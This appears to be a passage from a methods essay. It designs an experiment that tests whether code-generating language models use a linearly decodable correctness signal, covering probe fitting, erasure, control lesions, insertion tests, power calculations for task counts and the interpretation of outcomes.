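The test should measure how the lesion changes the programs the model writes, because a signal that affects how the model judges or repairs code may play no part in writing it. The probe therefore has to read the activations partway through a program, late enough that they reflect the code written so far as well as the task, but early enough that the signal can still change the rest of the code.

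For each task, the model writes ten programs, and the researcher keeps only the first 40 tokens of each. The probe reads the last token of this opening. In the lesion test, the intact and lesioned models continue the same openings, so differences between their programs cannot come from the openings.

The outcome of a single program is a noisy label for its opening. If an opening leads to a passing program 60 per cent of the time, one attempt will label it "fail" in 40 per cent of cases. The intact model should therefore continue each opening several times, with the majority outcome as the label. In their number game, Nwadike and colleagues used an exact label, whether the target was still reachable. That label would be of little use for code, since a model can rescue almost any bad opening by writing a second function that replaces the first.

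The 40-token cut is a compromise because correctness usually becomes easier to decode as the model writes, but a later cut leaves less of the program for the signal to affect. If no early probe beats chance within problems, there is no signal to lesion, and the researcher should test the verdict instead.

The choice of layer involves a similar compromise. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, studied how models come to refuse harmful requests. Swapping in activations from a harmless version of a request moved Llama away from refusing at layer 8, 12 or 14, but had no consistent effect at layer 16, apparently because the refusal was already determined by then. The researcher should therefore try several layers on separate development tasks instead of defaulting to the one where the probe is most accurate.

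### Fitting the probe and fixing the plan

A researcher could split BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks into 400 for fitting the probe and the eraser, 240 for choosing the settings, and 500 for the final test. All attempts at a task must stay in the same group. The researcher scores the probe by its within-problem AUROC and compares it with two baselines, the model's token probabilities and a classifier given only the text of the opening. If adding the probe to these baselines does not improve prediction, the lesion may test confidence or wording instead of correctness.

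With so many settings to choose, some combination will probably appear to work by chance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, guarded against this by preregistering the data split, the layers, the method for computing the direction, and six predictions with a numerical threshold for each, before computing any result on the held-out data. The preregistration for the test proposed here would also state the smallest drop in the pass rate that matters, for instance 5 percentage points.

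*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For a probe, the assumptions are that a small part of the activations holds the information, that the ablation removes all of that information, and that the measured output reflects the property in question. The refit check tests the second assumption, but only for the kind of probe that the researcher refits.

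### Erasing the signal

The eraser removes the average difference between passing and failing program openings for the same task. It should move activations towards the average for that task rather than the average for all tasks, to preserve differences in difficulty between tasks. The hook edits the activations at every program token, at the chosen layer and each later layer. The prompt's activations are the same for every attempt at the task, so the hook doesn't need to edit them.

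After each round, the researcher trains a fresh probe on the edited activations and removes more directions if that probe still succeeds. A reasonable rule is to stop when the confidence interval for the fresh probe's within-problem AUROC on the development tasks lies entirely below 0.53. The erasure may never reach this threshold, as Jiang found in most runs with larger models.

The hook should also be tested with the edit set to zero, which should leave every output exactly the same. This test won't detect an edit in the wrong place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, where a natural way to switch off one attention head is to set part of the attention mechanism's output to zero. But the model has already mixed the heads together by that point, so the edit removes a little of each head's output.

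### Control lesions

Each control lesion edits the same layers and tokens as the real one.

| Control lesion | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random subspaces with the same number of directions | Deleting that many directions harms the model |
| Random subspaces carrying the same variance | An edit of that size harms the model |
| A subspace fitted after shuffling the pass and fail labels within each task | The fitting procedure selects important directions whatever the labels are |

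The shuffled-label control comes from *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which also recommends measuring the size of each edit. Two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes if the activations extend much further along one of them.

Controls matched for variance can be misleading in some models. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension held 59 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions drawn to match the overall pattern of variation nearly all pointed along that dimension. Deleting them could severely damage the model for reasons unrelated to correctness and hide a real effect of the correctness lesion. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance before drawing the controls reduces this problem.

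A simple test compares the correctness lesion with 19 random lesions. If the correctness lesion is no different in kind from the random ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage.

Beating null controls at the decoding stage does not establish that a model uses the decoded information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features that were unusually active before particular words. This association test rejected all 16 null features. But when the researchers ablated features that had passed, only 45 per cent affected the prediction of their own word more than that of other words, compared with 0.5 per cent of matched controls. A real and informative association can therefore fail to predict a word-specific effect more than half the time.

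### Abilities that should survive

A lesion specific to correctness should produce programs that are wrong but still recognisable as programs. The researcher can check this in three ways:

- the share of programs that are valid Python
- the model's error when it predicts the next token of ordinary text and code
- its accuracy on an unrelated judgement about code, such as whether a program's running time grows faster than the length of its input

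The unrelated judgement should be about as hard for the intact model as judging correctness, because general damage tends to affect harder tasks first. In their truth experiment, Tiwari and colleagues also measured how far each deletion shifted next-token probabilities.

Each measure also needs a baseline that leaves it room to change. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, Llama already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the requests, so its refusal score could change little, and swapping the content of a request had erratic effects on it. The same swap consistently changed the model's moral judgements, which showed that the method worked. A code model that solves 98 per cent of tasks would pose the same problem, so the test should concentrate on tasks that the model solves perhaps 20 to 80 per cent of the time. The researcher should select these tasks using earlier samples, because selecting on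 the test results would bias the comparison.

A continuous measure can detect effects too small to change the generated program. For each opening, the researcher takes one passing and one failing continuation and calculates how much more probable the passing one is under the model.

### A lesion of programming language

The second lesion erases a decodable property that should not determine whether a program works. Programming language is a good candidate because Rahman and colleagues have shown that steering can change it. The prompts ask for either Python or Java. After each lesion, the researcher measures how often the model starts to write in the requested language and how often its continuation of a Python opening passes.

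The correctness lesion might lower the pass rate from 50 to 40 per cent and leave the choice of language at 98 per cent. If the language lesion lowered the choice of language to 60 per cent and left the pass rate at 50, the two results would form a double dissociation. The language lesion would also be a positive control, since it would show that this erasure method can change an output.

The language lesion might not be selective. If it made the model mix Python and Java syntax, more programs would fail and the dissociation would disappear. A property less connected to syntax, such as whether the comments are in English or Spanish, might then work better.

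### Inserting the signal

In the insertion test, the researcher runs the model on a passing and a failing opening of the same task, and copies the activations along the erased subspace from the passing run into the failing one. As controls, the researcher repeats the copy with random subspaces, with the whole activation vector, and between two passing openings.

The expected result depends on how the model uses the signal. If the signal helps later layers choose the right tokens, copying it from the passing opening into the faulty run should make the faulty program more likely to pass. If a low value instead triggers the model to fix the code, copying in a high value would remove that trigger and make the program less likely to pass.

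This ambiguity may explain some failures to improve code by steering. Steering towards "passing" could make a model's code worse if the model used correctness information as an alarm. The lesion can help separate the two uses, because it should mainly reduce recovery from faulty openings if the information is an alarm, but harm good and faulty openings alike if it is a guide. The effect on the verdict is easier to predict, since copying the signal from a passing program should always make "Yes" more likely.

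### What each outcome would establish

In the table, an output counts as harmed only if the correctness lesion does more damage than the controls. It counts as unharmed only if the confidence interval excludes the smallest drop that matters. If neither holds, the result is inconclusive.

| Fresh probe finds the signal | Pass rate harmed | Other abilities harmed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Writing correct programs depends on the erased information |
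| No | Yes | Yes | None, because general damage could explain the failures |
| No | No | No | The model can write equally good programs without the signal in linear form |
| No | No | Yes | The same, but the erased subspace also serves other abilities |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model depends on the deleted directions, but perhaps not on correctness information |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | No | None, because the information was still available |
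| Yes | No | Yes | None about correctness |

Half of the outcomes give no evidence about whether the model uses correctness information, and the fifth row is inconclusive. Usama and Chang did not report a refit check, so the small effects they found could belong in the seventh row.

In the first row, where the signal is necessary for the program's quality, a successful insertion test would show that the signal can also change the program. In the third row, it would show only that the signal can influence the program, not that the model needs it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also draws this distinction.

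### The number of tasks

To find out how many tasks the experiment needs, the researcher compares the intact and lesioned models on each task. Tasks with the same outcome in both runs do not show which model is better, so the calculation depends on the share c that change outcome. For a net drop of d, the approximate number of tasks is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of size d. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) use versions of this formula. If 15 per cent of tasks change outcome and the net drop is 5 points, then

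n = 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470

In such an experiment, the lesion would break about 47 programs and fix about 24. If each change were equally likely to break a program or fix one, the net loss would have a standard deviation of √71, or about 8.4 programs. The expected net loss of 23 or 24 is 2.8 times that standard deviation, which matches the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) gives the sizes of HumanEval and BigCodeBench. With 15 per cent of tasks changing outcome, the benchmarks compare as follows:

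| Test set | Tasks | Smallest drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering test on DiffuCoder | 30 | None |
| HumanEval | 164 | 8.5 points |
| MBPP+ | Almost 400 | About 5.5 points |
| Di Cicco's LiveCodeBench tasks | 444 | 5.1 points |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 3.2 points |

For 30 tasks, the formula gives 19.8 points, but the drop could not exceed 15 points even if every changed outcome were a loss. Five losses and no gains would still give a p-value of 0.06. A test with 30 tasks therefore cannot detect a moderate effect, though it can detect a collapse that changes many more outcomes, such as the one Miglani and colleagues saw when they steered towards failing.

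These figures assume that every task is available for the test. Using half of MBPP+ to fit the probe would raise the smallest detectable drop to nearly 8 points. Miglani and colleagues used every task to test their probes by dividing the tasks into five groups and testing on each group a probe fitted on the other four. A lesion test could do the same with five erasers, each fitted on four groups and tested on the fifth.

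The test needs more tasks if the lesion changes many outcomes in both directions. In Kotawala's example, one model solves 65 per cent of tasks and the other 60 per cent, and their outcomes differ on about a third of tasks. Detecting this 5-point difference takes 1,028 tasks. Comparing the correctness lesion with a single random lesion can also require more tasks. If each lesion independently changes 15 per cent of outcomes, the two lesioned models will differ on 25.5 per cent of tasks, and by the same calculation, detecting a 5-point difference takes 800 tasks. Averaging over many random lesions reduces this number.

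If the lesion produced equal numbers of gains and losses across 470 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend 3.5 percentage points either way, so this null result would rule out a drop of 5 points but not one of 3.

### Repeated samples

When a model samples its tokens at random, two runs of the intact model can also have different outcomes. Running each task several times reduces this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, replaces c in the formula with

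ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K

where K is the number of samples per task from each model. ω² is the variance of the true differences between the models from task to task, and the σ² terms are the average sampling variances within a task. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one sample to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

If 0.03 of the lesion test's 0.15 variance comes from true differences between tasks and 0.12 from sampling, taking five samples per task reduces the total to 0.03 + 0.12/5 = 0.054. The number of tasks needed then falls from 470 to about 170, which makes HumanEval almost large enough. More samples could not bring the number below 94, because they do not reduce the variance between tasks.

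Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to find that repetition helps much less. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14 per cent. On about 80 per cent of problems, the five runs either all passed or all failed, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

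A lesion test compares two versions of a model on the same problems. This cancels much of the variation in difficulty, so sampling makes up a larger part of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a paired comparison with one sample per task needs a difference of 8 points to reach statistical significance. Averaging over many samples lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

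The researcher must treat the task as the unit of analysis. Zhou and colleagues found that counting five runs on each of 99 tasks as 495 independent results made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new tasks.

Stopping the experiment as soon as the result looks convincing would invalidate ordinary confidence intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. Asiaee also requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions the result is meant to cover, since a model can still work after mild edits but fail after severe ones.

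### Information that the lesion may miss

The third row of the outcome table refers only to the signal "in linear form" because no known method removes every nonlinear trace. Existing benchmarks are of little help in predicting how completely a method would erase correctness information. CausalGym, which *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* used to compare four editing methods, tests grammatical properties, and a method that works on those may not work on correctness.

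If a lesion erases the signal at only one layer, the model may rebuild it from the program's text at later layers, so a null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. Erasing the signal at every later layer as well makes rebuilding harder, but each additional edit increases the risk of general damage. A positive result from a lesion at twenty layers therefore needs especially good controls.

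A signal can also be too weak to detect at any one token but detectable across many. Suppose the activations for passing and failing programs differ at each token by a tenth of a standard deviation. A probe that reads one token would have an AUROC of 0.53. If the noise were independent across tokens, an attention head that averaged 100 tokens would reduce the noise tenfold, and the AUROC of the average would be 0.76. The noise is probably correlated, which would make the gain smaller, but the refit check should still include a probe that reads many tokens together.

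### Correctness without a separate signal

The hardest objection applies even if the experiment produces the result in the first row. Miglani and colleagues point out that a probe may read the consequences of a successful computation. A train's speed predicts whether it will arrive on time, and slowing the train makes it late, but nothing on board has to track whether it is on time. Similarly, a model's activations could predict whether a program will pass without containing any assessment of the program.

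For example, suppose a task requires the right loop limit and the right return value. The activations hold two numbers, each of which is 1 if the model has worked out the corresponding part and 0 if it hasn't. The program passes only if both are 1, so a probe finds the direction (1, 1). Deleting that direction has the following effect:

| Before | After | Original program |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Passes |
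| (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | Fails |
| (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | Fails |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Fails |

If the two partial failures are equally common, passing and failing programs have the same average after the deletion, and a newly trained linear probe cannot separate them. The model also fails on programs it used to get right, because the deletion removed the loop limit and the return value. Its syntax and other judgements may be unaffected. This would be the best possible result for the claim that the model uses correctness information, even though the model never represented correctness separately from the parts of the solution.

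The claim would still be true by the definition of use adopted here, since removing the information changed the output as predicted. But it would be misleading to say that the model had assessed whether its program was correct. One way to look for a separate assessment is to fit the signal on one kind of task, such as text processing, and lesion it on another, such as arithmetic. A general assessment should transfer better than parts of a particular solution. Correctness directions transferred poorly between benchmarks in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that they reflect a general assessment.

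For verdicts, a more direct test uses two tasks and two programs:

| Task | Program returns max(xs) | Program returns min(xs) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest number | Correct | Wrong |
| Find the smallest number | Wrong | Correct |

Each task and each program appears equally often in correct and incorrect pairs, so neither alone can predict whether a pair is correct. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined the two. If erasing the signal the probe reads ruined the model's verdicts but left it able to state what the task requires and what the program returns, the model would have lost the comparison but kept the information needed to make it.

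No equally clean test exists for a program that the model is still writing. A model can write max(xs) because the task asks for the largest number, without comparing the program with the task. In that case there is no separate correctness signal to remove, and a lesion that makes the program fail has removed part of the computation that writes it.
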